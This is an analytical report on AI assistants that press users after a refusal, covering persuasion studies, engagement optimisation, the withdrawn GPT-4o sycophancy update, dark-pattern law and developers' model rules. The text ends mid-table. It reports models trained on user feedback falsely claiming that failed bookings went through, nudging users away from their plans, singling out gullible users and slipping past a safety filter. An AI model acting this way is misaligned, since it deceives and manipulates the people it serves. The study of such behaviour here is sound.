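The measure counts every attempt to persuade equally, however clumsy, and no real person has to change their mind. The researchers chose it partly because testing whether a model can talk people into terrorism would be unethical. It works well as a test of safeguards, but a high score doesn't mean that a model can persuade anyone, and a model that seldom tries may still be very effective when it does.

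*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) contains the newest results by developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the plainly harmful statements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried in about 90% of cases with its reasoning set to low and about 25% with it set to high. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35%. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, tried much less often than Gemini 3 Pro. All three companies have since released newer models.

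The gap between companies shows that developers can train a model to refuse such instructions, but the same models may follow an ordinary sales instruction. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still agreed to argue for conspiracy theories, or for weakening human control over AI, in at least 80% of cases. In the book experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 promoted sponsored titles about as effectively as the other four models.

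APE comes closer to testing nagging than its topic suggests, because the simulated user has already objected before the model writes its first reply. The version in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, scores every turn and can run for ten turns. To test for nagging, a researcher would have to replace the harmful statements with something like a subscription offer, and have the simulated user decline it and change the subject.

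### What happened after people said no

In most of these studies, the decision came after the conversation ended, so the assistant had no chance to respond to a refusal.

| Study | How people could refuse | What the system did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political opinions | Disagree, or leave after two exchanges and still receive the fee | Still had instructions to persuade anyone who stayed; nothing once they left |
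| El and Zou | Prefer the other of two pitches | Nothing, as each pitch was a single message |
| Salvi and colleagues | Choose a book without a sponsor, or take $1 | Nothing after the choice |
| *Just Ask for a Table* | Not applicable, as the tests used prompts rather than customers | Not tested |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Give nothing | No further appeal; the researchers offered a new choice months later |
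| Choi and colleagues | Refuse to pay, hang up or not answer | Warned of consequences and called again |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Turn down the petition, donation, investment or product trial | Nothing, as these requests followed the chat |
| Kowal and colleagues | Simulated users objected at the start but could not leave | Continued for a set number of turns if the model was willing |

Participants in the political experiments needed only two exchanges to be paid but stayed for seven on average, so most must have found the arguments tolerable. But they had signed up for a study, whereas someone who opens a budgeting tool to check her electricity bill hasn't agreed to be persuaded of anything.

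The search tool in the book experiment limited one kind of repetition by leaving out any book it had already returned. Each new search therefore gave the assistant a different sponsored title to promote, though it could still mention earlier ones. If a shop has only one subscription to sell, its assistant can only offer the plan the customer has already refused.

The researchers could extend the experiment by keeping the assistant available after a participant chose an unsponsored book and counting how often it brought up the sponsored ones again.

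### Persuasion the user has asked for

Kowal and colleagues cite helping people quit smoking as a good use for persuasive models. Suppose a man tells an assistant that he wants to quit and asks it to argue with him whenever he writes that he is about to light a cigarette. The goal is his own. If the assistant answered "That's your decision", it would be respecting the wrong choice, because he asked for help resisting the urge.

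When he writes, "I'm having one anyway," the assistant should make its case, and do so again the next evening, because he invited the repetition. If he writes, "I don't want to do this any more," he is withdrawing that invitation, not just expressing a craving.

The hard case is a man who said at the start, "Don't let me talk you out of it." If he later tells the assistant to stop, it could remind him once of that request and ask whether he still wants it to stop. If he does, it should. Otherwise he could escape his own instructions only by deleting the app, and he might then lose help he would have welcomed a week later.

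If an assistant helping a man quit smoking is scored on whether he promises not to smoke tonight, it can raise its score by pressing him until he promises, and he may do so just to end the conversation. Counting days without a cigarette is closer to what he wants, but the assistant would have to rely on his reports. If it makes lapses unpleasant to admit, he can stop admitting them.

People also accept persuasion that serves someone else's goal. There is nothing wrong with an assistant making an honest case for donating to a charity or buying from a bookseller, provided the user knows whom the assistant represents. This is harder to justify once the user has said no, because they have already heard the case and only the charity or bookseller still wants the conversation to continue.

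## Training and product choices that reward longer use

A bookseller or a charity wants one particular decision from the user. Most companies that run chat assistants also want people to keep using the product. Engagement optimisation means choosing models or features by how long, how often or how much people use them. It can favour pressure even if nobody has told the assistant to sell anything, because a user who has to refuse a second time is still using the product.

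A company can optimise for engagement during training by adjusting the model to write more of the replies that kept people interested. It can also do so after training through A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of the product. The company then keeps the version with higher engagement.

### Ratings, length and return visits

Those numbers usually come from three signals that people tend to lump together: users' ratings of replies, often given with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button; the number of messages or minutes; and whether someone comes back the next day, week or month.

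Suppose the woman with the budgeting assistant has just declined the paid plan. The assistant could reply "All right" or "Are you sure? It pays for itself in two months."

The second reply might get a thumbs-down, which would count against it. But many people never rate replies, and a rating covers the whole reply. If the assistant puts the offer at the end of a good answer about her electricity bill, she may give the reply a thumbs-up because of the answer, and that rating would reward the offer too.

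Conversation length is the signal most likely to reward asking again after a user refuses, because a second refusal makes the conversation longer, as does a repeated goodbye on a companion app. It discourages pressure only if the user gets annoyed enough to close the app earlier than she otherwise would have.

Return visits take longer to measure and could rise or fall when an assistant pesters a user. She may not open it the next week. But she may also come back despite the annoyance because all her accounts are in it, and the count of return visits includes any she makes to look for the cancel button.

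Users who have longer conversations can also return less often. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined the use of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest conversations started fewer conversations than average, and the 10% who returned most often had shorter ones. This correlation doesn't show that long conversations drove people away. Some people may have spent one long evening testing the chatbot's limits and then lost interest.

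### What Chai gained by rewarding continuation

Chai Research runs an app with characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested engagement signals on the app's customers. Their chatbot drafted four replies to each message, a second model scored them, and the software sent the highest-scoring one.

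The researchers trained three versions of the scoring model on past conversations. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and the third whether the user would do both. Each version ran for 30 days with its own group of new users, and the researchers compared these groups with users whose chatbot had no scoring model.

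| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The often-quoted 30% gain in retention is relative. If 10% of ordinary users were still active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13%. Irvine and colleagues don't give the actual rate.

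The paper's table doesn't support its abstract's claim that conversations up to 70% longer translate into a retention gain of more than 30%. The version with the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, and the version that lengthened them most retained the fewest people of the three. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two versions is probably real, but the gap between the second and third could be chance.

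A user who asks for a different reply is rejecting the first one, so the second version learned from a mild kind of refusal. It kept people coming back while barely lengthening their conversations. This offers some hope that respecting a refusal can be good business, but asking for a better line from a fictional character is very different from turning down a subscription.

Users gave 84% of rated replies the maximum of four stars, and a scoring model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars had almost no effect on conversation length. Models that predicted whether a reply would avoid the lowest ratings lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, which suggests that low ratings were more informative than high ones.

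The continuation label is more worrying when a user tries to leave. In its simplest form, it marks a reply as engaging if the user writes anything afterwards. Say a man tells a chatbot character, "I'm off to bed." If the character answers "Sleep well" and he closes the app, that reply gets a 0. If it answers "Already?" and he types "Yes, I'm exhausted", it gets a 1. Irvine and colleagues later required two further messages. Under that rule, a reply that drew only one more goodbye would get a 0, but one that started a short argument would still get a 1.

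They didn't report whether their chatbot learned to do this, or examine what the winning replies contained. The farewell experiments on companion apps show that such replies can lead to extra messages, but not that this kind of training produced the replies. Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes; for example, making Chai's chatbot one second slower shortened conversations by 3%.

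### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Chai's chatbot filtered the replies of one fixed model, while Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) changed the model itself in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave each reply positive or negative feedback. Training made replies with positive feedback more likely and replies with negative feedback less likely. The researchers then repeated the process with fresh conversations from the updated model.

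In one setting, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking if they were sure about going to New York in that weather.

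The assistant's question pressures a user who has already decided to make a booking. Training favoured replies that made her want the booking less, because the assistant would get a bad rating if she kept asking for it. Nobody designed this pressure, and no company earned anything from it.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the manipulation by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the assistant more often nudged people away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as three quarters of the total, didn't help much in the settings they tested.

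Another setting resembled therapy. Users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and the researchers varied how many users rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to identify them using background notes about their character, which implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The model could also learn to target susceptible users from other cues.

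The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. In the version with 2% susceptible users, the difference disappeared. If training can teach a model to single out susceptible users, an assistant might learn to accept a refusal from most users and press only those who tend to give in. A company looking at average complaints would see little sign of this. This is an inference, because none of the simulated users turned down an offer and then heard it again.

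The experiment also can't show how often real people give such feedback, because the researchers built it into the simulation. It does show that models can learn through training to find and exploit bad feedback where it exists, and larger models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. Most of the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried optimising over as many as ten, but training became unstable, so they couldn't test whether a model learns to wear someone down.

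Both studies used models that are now outdated. The most informative later case comes from a product that had hundreds of millions of users.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained that it flattered them excessively. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

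OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI writes that each change "may have played a part" and that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift, but doesn't show how much of the flattery came from ratings.

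The update had also done well in A/B tests, which covered ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that people who tried the new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was "too eager to keep the conversation going" and validated users in over-the-top language, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage results.

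Users returned most often to the most eager version, although pestering might be expected to drive them away. They may have liked the flattery enough to put up with the eagerness. The test was too short to show whether they would still have liked it months later. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

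Public complaints, unlike the tests, led OpenAI to restore an earlier version within days. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chief executive described that version as also too flattering, and that OpenAI kept it partly because it was better at maths, science and coding.

### Why a flattering model might accept a no

Training a model to please users can make it less likely to nag them. When a user declines a backup, the most pleasing reply may be "Good call, you don't need one." A model trained on ratings could learn to drop the suggestion immediately and praise the refusal, even if the folder holds the only copy of something important. A model trained less heavily for approval might repeat the warning, which could help the user or pester them.

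An assistant that drops one suggestion can still make another. HH was apparently both agreeable and eager, and an assistant like that could praise a user for refusing a table and then offer a chart.

The booking experiment also shows how an assistant trained to please users can come to press them. Such an assistant will give in when that earns approval. But when giving a user what she wants would lead to a result she dislikes, the assistant can earn more approval by changing what she wants. A refusal could create the same situation. If a man denies his assistant access to his calendar and then asks it to arrange a meeting, the assistant can admit that it can't do this well, or it can keep asking for access.

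Nobody appears to have measured which tendency is stronger after an ordinary refusal. A developer could test this by giving the same declined proposals to a model before and after training on ratings. The developer would need to count how often each version repeated the proposal, made a new offer of any kind, or withdrew a sound warning.

### Closing offers and withheld answers

Many assistants end their answers with an offer to do more. These offers can save the user some typing and may help people who don't know what the assistant can do. They also lengthen conversations, so a product team that counts messages will tend to like them.

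A teaser goes further by holding back part of the answer. Joshi and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT conversation in which the assistant mentions something interesting and adds, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is." They compare this to infinite scrolling on social media. Like the companion's "one more thing," a teaser relies on curiosity.

OpenAI reduced these teasers in March 2026. It released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) described the model as an improvement in tone and conversational flow that reflected user feedback. OpenAI adjusted the model again later that month, and the release note said that fewer responses would end with phrases such as "if you want" and "you'll never believe", according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*. Reddit users had called the teasers annoying, and some wrote that they had stopped using ChatGPT.

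The promise of fewer such endings named particular phrases. A model can stop using a phrase and still write the same kind of ending in other words, as the developer who tried to ban "want me to" discovered. A better measure would be how often the assistant leaves out something that belongs in the answer, however it words the ending.

Users have had some control over closing offers, but it hasn't always worked as they expected. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* describes a journalist's attempts to stop them. Switching off the setting "Show follow up suggestions in chats" made no difference, and neither did the custom instruction "Do not ask follow-up questions". The offers stopped in a new chat after the journalist wrote that ChatGPT should never end a response by asking a question.

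In *Disable or Customize the "Follow Up" Suggestions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users discuss the suggested prompts that appear after each response. One user had turned them off on a computer but still saw them on a phone and couldn't find the same switch there. The setting may remove only those prompts and leave follow-ups in the model's own text, though a user who reads its name would reasonably think she had declined both.

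The instruction that worked is also too broad. The journalist wanted to stop unrequested offers, but an assistant that can never end a reply with a question can't ask which of two files the user wants deleted. And one successful chat doesn't show that the instruction would keep working for months.

### Messages the assistant sends first

A closing offer follows a message from the user, but an assistant can also write first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe "dots", agents introduced in September 2026 that keep working between conversations. Since 28 October, some subscribers in the United States have been able to text with their dots, which also text them unprompted with updates that may be relevant.

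People have to turn this feature on, unlike notifications that an app sends until someone turns them off. Someone waiting for a delayed flight may be glad of an unprompted text. But a user who agrees to updates hasn't agreed to hear again about everything she has declined. If she tells the dot not to look for a cheaper phone contract, a text about phone contracts the following week interrupts whatever else she is doing, which a line at the end of an answer doesn't.

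In October, OpenAI also added a test feature to Codex, its programming assistant, that suggests the user's next message. The suggestions are on by default for eligible subscribers, who can switch them off. Pressing Tab accepts a suggestion, but the user still has to send it.

OpenAI's suggested replies could make agreeing easier than refusing. If the assistant proposes a change and the message box suggests "Yes, go ahead", the user can agree with two key presses but has to type out a refusal. The feature could equally suggest "No, leave it as it is", and OpenAI doesn't report how often it suggests either reply. Those frequencies would be worth measuring, because small differences in effort matter a good deal in ordinary on-screen interfaces.

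Some features shorten sessions instead. Since August 2026, ChatGPT's mobile app has been able to detect when a background voice conversation seems inactive. It asks whether the user is still there and ends the session if nobody responds, which suggests that recorded minutes are not the company's only concern.

### The break reminder

ChatGPT also suggests a break during long sessions. In the version that Joshi and colleagues criticise, "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the other choice, "This was helpful", is small text without a border. They classify the design as reduced friction, which means making the option that suits the company easier than the alternative.

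Their criticism seems fair, although the button's size is only part of the problem. Many people who see the reminder will want to finish what they are doing, so a clear way to continue is useful. The other button's label is worse because it reads like a rating of the reminder, and someone who wants to stop may not realise that it is the button for stopping. Making the buttons the same size and labelling them "Keep chatting" and "Stop for now" would fix both problems.

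A company could run an A/B test to find out whether the reminder reduces use, but it would also have to decide what result it wanted. A team judged on minutes of use will see shorter sessions as a failure, even if they would count as a success by a measure of whether people stop when they mean to.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused the difference, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. But the result makes it hard to treat more use as evidence that people are better off.

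### Upgrades and advertising

How a company earns money affects what kind of use it wants. It mainly needs flat-fee subscribers to renew, whereas a free user with a message limit may pay when she reaches it. Joshi and colleagues found ChatGPT counting down the remaining messages on its better model and urging the user to upgrade "to keep the conversation going".

OpenAI has brought advertisements to ChatGPT, which makes free conversations valuable because each additional exchange is another place where an ad could appear. In August 2026, the company announced unlimited text chats for users of its free and cheapest plans, subject to safeguards against abuse. That removes one reason to interrupt people with an upgrade offer, but it also leaves more room for ads in long conversations. The company didn't give advertising as its reason, and unlimited chats also make the free product better for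 users.

In its July 2026 release note on health features, OpenAI promises not to use connected medical records, Apple Health data or conversations that draw on them to target advertisements. As worded, the promise covers test results that a user links, but not symptoms she types into an ordinary chat without connecting anything.

The promise also concerns which advertisements people see, but a refusal raises a different issue. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he doesn't want another credit card. An advertiser might still pay to show him one, and his remark even reveals that he has been thinking about cards. A rule against using his medical records wouldn't stop this. Stopping it would take a rule that treats his refusal as a reason not to show the advertisement, whether in a labelled box or in the assistant's own answer.

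Joshi and colleagues point out that ChatGPT suggested products before it carried advertisements, and that users couldn't see whether a suggestion came from their own history, a search index or a commercial arrangement. If an assistant suggests the same product again after a user has declined it, the user can't tell which of these was the reason.

### Whether engagement optimisation entrenches pressure

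The argument that it does has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Companies choose replies or models partly by how much people use them | Documented at Chai and OpenAI |
| Choosing replies this way increases use | Measured at Chai in 2023, on a companion app |
| Training on user feedback can produce manipulation | Measured with simulated users; the GPT-4o update is a real case of flattery with several possible causes |
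| Pressure after a refusal increases use | Measured for goodbyes within a single session; inferred for declined offers |
| Engagement optimisation teaches assistants to press people who have declined | Inferred |
| Pressure costs the company customers | People reported that they would quit a fictional app, and some ChatGPT users wrote that they had left; the size of any real loss is unknown |

A skeptic could dispute the last step of the argument. Users can leave, and if pestering drives them away, companies have a selfish reason to stop it. OpenAI responded to loud complaints about both flattery and teasers.

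The trouble is that an A/B test can detect the gain from pressure much more easily than the loss. Imagine that a company takes 20,000 people who have declined its paid plan and asks half of them again. These numbers are invented:

| After one month | Left alone | Asked again |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bought the plan | 50 | 150 |
| Stopped using the app | 3,000 | 3,100 |

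Asking again tripled sales, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. It may also have driven away 100 people, one for every extra sale. But about 3,000 people left each group anyway, and with numbers that large, chance alone often produces a gap of 60 or 70, so the company can't be confident that asking again caused the extra 100 departures. A manager who looks only at the sales result will keep having the assistant ask again.

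The manager might do the same with perfect information. If a new subscriber is worth more than a free user who leaves, the company profits from gaining one and losing the other. Losing customers restrains the company only if it loses many or loses valuable ones, and neither depends much on how unpleasant it is to be asked again.

If a chatbot's habit has increased usage, removing it will probably reduce usage. OpenAI faced something similar with warmth when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The model was less validating, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside experts considered it safer, but some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and regards return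 visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Some users protested when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people. The protesters were asking for warmth, and nothing suggests that they also wanted an assistant to argue with their refusals. Usage figures can't separate the two, because someone who returns for the warmth and puts up with the pressure is counted the same way as someone who likes both.

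A company could test the effect of respecting refusals on its own by keeping the assistant's tone the same, leaving a random group of users alone after every refusal, and comparing that group with other users for a year. This would show whether respecting a no costs money or saves it. The company would also give up the extra sales from pressing that group for a year, which a team with a quarterly target may be reluctant to do.

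## Laws, company rules and tools that protect a refusal

A company that earns money by asking again may not stop unless someone else sets a limit. Several laws set such limits, though their drafters mostly had pop-ups, privacy banners and sales calls in mind. To see how they would apply to chat, suppose the woman with the budgeting assistant declines the paid plan, and the assistant offers it again in each of its next three replies.

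### Laws on asking again

| Law | Whom it binds | What it limits | The three offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small companies | Interfaces that manipulate users or distort their choices | Probably not covered |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses that deal with consumers | Persistent, unwanted sales approaches | Arguably covered |
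| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 5(2) | Very large firms that the European Commission has named as "gatekeepers" | Repeated requests to combine personal data or use it for advertising | Not covered |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Larger businesses, and those that trade heavily in Californians' data | Requests to sell or share data after someone has opted out | Not covered |
| India's dark-pattern guidelines | Platforms, sellers and advertisers that serve India | Nagging and confirm shaming for commercial gain | Covered |

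Article 25 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission issue guidance on repeatedly asking users for a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups. The Act defines an interface as any software, so a chat window qualifies. But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which spread their users' information to the public, and a private chat about household bills doesn't do that. Article 25 also excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, such as sales offers to consumers.

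That directive, from 2005, fits the case better. It bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, fax, email "or other remote media". A chat window is arguably one of these media, but the company could reply that the woman started the conversation herself. A court could then apply the general rule on aggressive selling. Persistence counts under that rule, but the selling must also significantly reduce the customer's freedom of choice, and three polite sentences may not do that.

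The Digital Markets Act and California's privacy law set much more precise limits, but only on requests about personal data. When a user refuses to let a gatekeeper combine her data, the Digital Markets Act lets the gatekeeper ask again for the same purpose no more than once within a year. In California, a business must wait at least 12 months before asking someone who has opted out of the sale or sharing of her data to reconsider. If the assistant had asked the woman three more times for permission to sell her spending history, California's rule would have forbidden all three requests, but it doesn't apply to requests for her money.

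California's regulations also prohibit businesses from offering only "Yes" and "Ask me later" when they seek consent to sell data, because neither option lets people decline. The Instagram dialog box with only "OK" and "Not Now" has the same flaw, but it is about notifications, so the regulation doesn't apply.

India's guidelines fit the three offers best. The country's consumer protection authority issued them in November 2023, and they list 13 dark patterns. They define nagging as disrupting and annoying a user with repeated requests, information, options or interruptions to bring about a transaction, unless the user has specifically permitted it. The definition doesn't require a button or a pop-up. Confirm shaming, another pattern on the list, covers any phrase, video or audio that uses fear, shame, ridicule or guilt to make someone buy something or keep a subscription, so it would also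 cover the remark about the woman's family.

Both Indian definitions require a commercial aim, so they exclude a coding assistant that keeps proposing to postpone bug fixes, and probably a chatbot that keeps telling people to go to bed. The European directive has much the same gap. Consumer law deals with pressure that serves a seller. When the repetition serves nobody, a user can complain or switch products, but will struggle to find a law the company has broken.

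### Pending European rules

The European Commission has been planning a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law on dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text before the Act can become law.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a waiting period for consent requests in its Digital Omnibus package. If someone refuses to let a website or app save or read personal data on her device, the website or app would have to wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. Like the rules for gatekeepers, this wouldn't affect sales offers.

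Since June 2026, EU countries have had to apply rules on financial contracts sold at a distance. These rules could matter more to a budgeting tool that also sells insurance or credit. They list three interface practices, including repeated requests, but require each country to act against only one of them.

Waiting periods are attractive because an investigator needs only two dates to check them, but they would work poorly as a rule for everything an assistant proposes. An assistant should not have to wait six months to mention that a folder holds someone's only tax records, and six months is too short if the person wrote "never". A general law would need exceptions for new information, changed circumstances, serious risks and users who invite the assistant to raise the subject again, and companies could dispute whether each one applied.

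### Manipulation, harm and goodbyes

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they belong to a platform. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, even if that isn't the objective. But the ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

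Three plain offers don't meet this test, because they leave the woman as well informed as before. "Savings Guard" conceals something, but a small monthly charge is hardly significant harm for most people. The companion that threatened suicide when its user tried to leave is a more plausible case, but a regulator would have to show that the technique was purposeful, which is difficult when another user wrote the character.

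Some American states have passed laws about companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, also requires such a procedure, and a break reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Neither law prohibits a companion chatbot from pressing users to stay after they say goodbye.

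Washington State's House Bill 2225, which passed in 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, deals with goodbyes. Operators will have to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete an account. That would cover "I exist solely for you, remember?" It covers teasers such as "one more thing" less clearly, because they involve no show of distress. Teasers kept people talking longest in the farewell experiment. The provision doesn't protect adults, who were the participants in that experiment.

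### The Amazon Prime case

American regulators have also acted against companies that make it hard to say no. In June 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and deliberately complicated cancellation. Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after the long Greek epic, and the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and 15 options in it.

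Amazon settled in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to provide a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling easy. The button may no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", an example of confirmshaming.

The FTC relied partly on a 2010 law that requires informed consent to recurring online charges and a simple way to stop them. That law wouldn't stop the three offers made to the woman with the budgeting assistant, because she never subscribed. It could help a subscriber who asked the assistant to cancel and had to turn down three discounts first.

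In 2023 the FTC proposed a rule that would have required sellers to ask customers who were trying to cancel whether they wanted to hear offers before pitching any, and to cancel immediately if they said no. The agency dropped this requirement from the final version in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The companies that make the models also publish rules for how the models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product, then instructions from the user.

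The October edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) forbids OpenAI's models to pursue revenue or upgrades for OpenAI or other companies that provide language models. In one example, a user on ChatGPT's free plan is curious about upgrading but short of money. The assistant should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough, and it would break the rule by saying "You should definitely upgrade!"

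The ban on upselling doesn't protect the budgeting company's customers from its offers, because the company is a developer that uses a model. In another example, a shop tells the assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products, and OpenAI treats complying as correct. A developer's instructions outrank a user's, so an instruction to recommend the paid plan could override a user's request to stop offering it. OpenAI does prohibit using its models for manipulation, which should rule out the guilt trip, but it is harder to classify a polite repeat of the offer as manipulation.

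Under the Model Spec, a user's refusal should generally last unless it conflicts with a developer's instruction. A user's instruction stands until a later message contradicts it, replaces it or makes it irrelevant. If the assistant can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. The assistant's own messages carry no authority, so a proposal the user ignored shouldn't be treated as a decision. But OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations and users may not know which parts the model can still access.

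OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and being clear about what the assistant can do. The notes list no change to the rules on upselling or steering, but they leave out small edits made in both updates.

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution and uses it in training. The two companies take nearly the same position on disagreement. OpenAI wants its assistant to push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but to respect her final decision. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) gives the example of a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong. Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug her way. This is close to giving one clear warning and leaving the decision to the user, though neither company specifies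 what to do if the same disagreement comes up a week later.

The constitution is more direct about engagement. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and should not encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the subject through a rule about relationships, under which the assistant may not undermine a user's wish for human company or escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative. The examples for this rule involve loneliness, romantic feelings and breakups, but not a user who is trying to log off.

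Anthropic's rules on sales leave a gap similar to OpenAI's. Claude should follow an operator's instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, and selling subscriptions is an obvious reason. The constitution forbids operators from having Claude use false urgency, emotional exploitation or threats against users. That would protect the woman from an invented deadline but not from a third polite mention of the paid plan.

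Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, partly because a narrow rule can have broad effects on a model. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, could learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. This is a good reason not to repeat a helpline number after every message. But they also accept that rules make violations easier to identify. An outsider can check whether a company waited 12 months much more easily than whether Claude behaved like a trusted friend.

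### Whether models follow these documents

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One language model wrote prompts for each rule, another answered them, and a third judged whether the answers complied. In the main comparison, each company's own model judged the answers from that company's models, on the reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its maker's rules by its maker's standards.

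Anthropic's models complied with their company's rules in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the newest Claude model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's rules were its 2023 constitution, and Google's rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot. The three sets of rules also differ, so a company could score well by setting less demanding rules.

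The judges sometimes applied rules too literally. One OpenAI rule required models to respond to immediate danger with a disclaimer and generic safety advice, so the judges marked models down for giving detailed CPR instructions, although CPR could have saved the person's life. A judge that applied a rule against repetition just as literally would penalise an assistant for mentioning the tax records.

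OpenAI has since published its own audit, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 prompts to test whether models follow 225 parts of the Model Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the judge, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of the improvement over GPT-4o was to be expected, because OpenAI had changed the rules after training GPT-4o.

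Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they aren't weighted by how important a rule is or how often it matters in practice. The audit also has fewer than three prompts for each part of the document, too few to show much about any single rule. The prompts are short conversations, so a model could score 100% and still bring back a rejected offer 20 messages later. Longer conversations are among the planned additions.

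### Warnings during the conversation

Company rules leave users dependent on the company. *AI Watchdog* tested a separate program that checks the conversation for dark patterns. When it detects one, an animated dog beside the chat barks, names the suspected type and asks the user to think again.

The researchers split the 150 participants into five groups of 30 and scripted dark patterns at ten points in the trip-planning and research tasks. Two groups got a briefing on dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. Two other groups got the dog's warnings during the chat. People in one could dismiss a warning, while those in the other had to type a reply before continuing.

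| Protection | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
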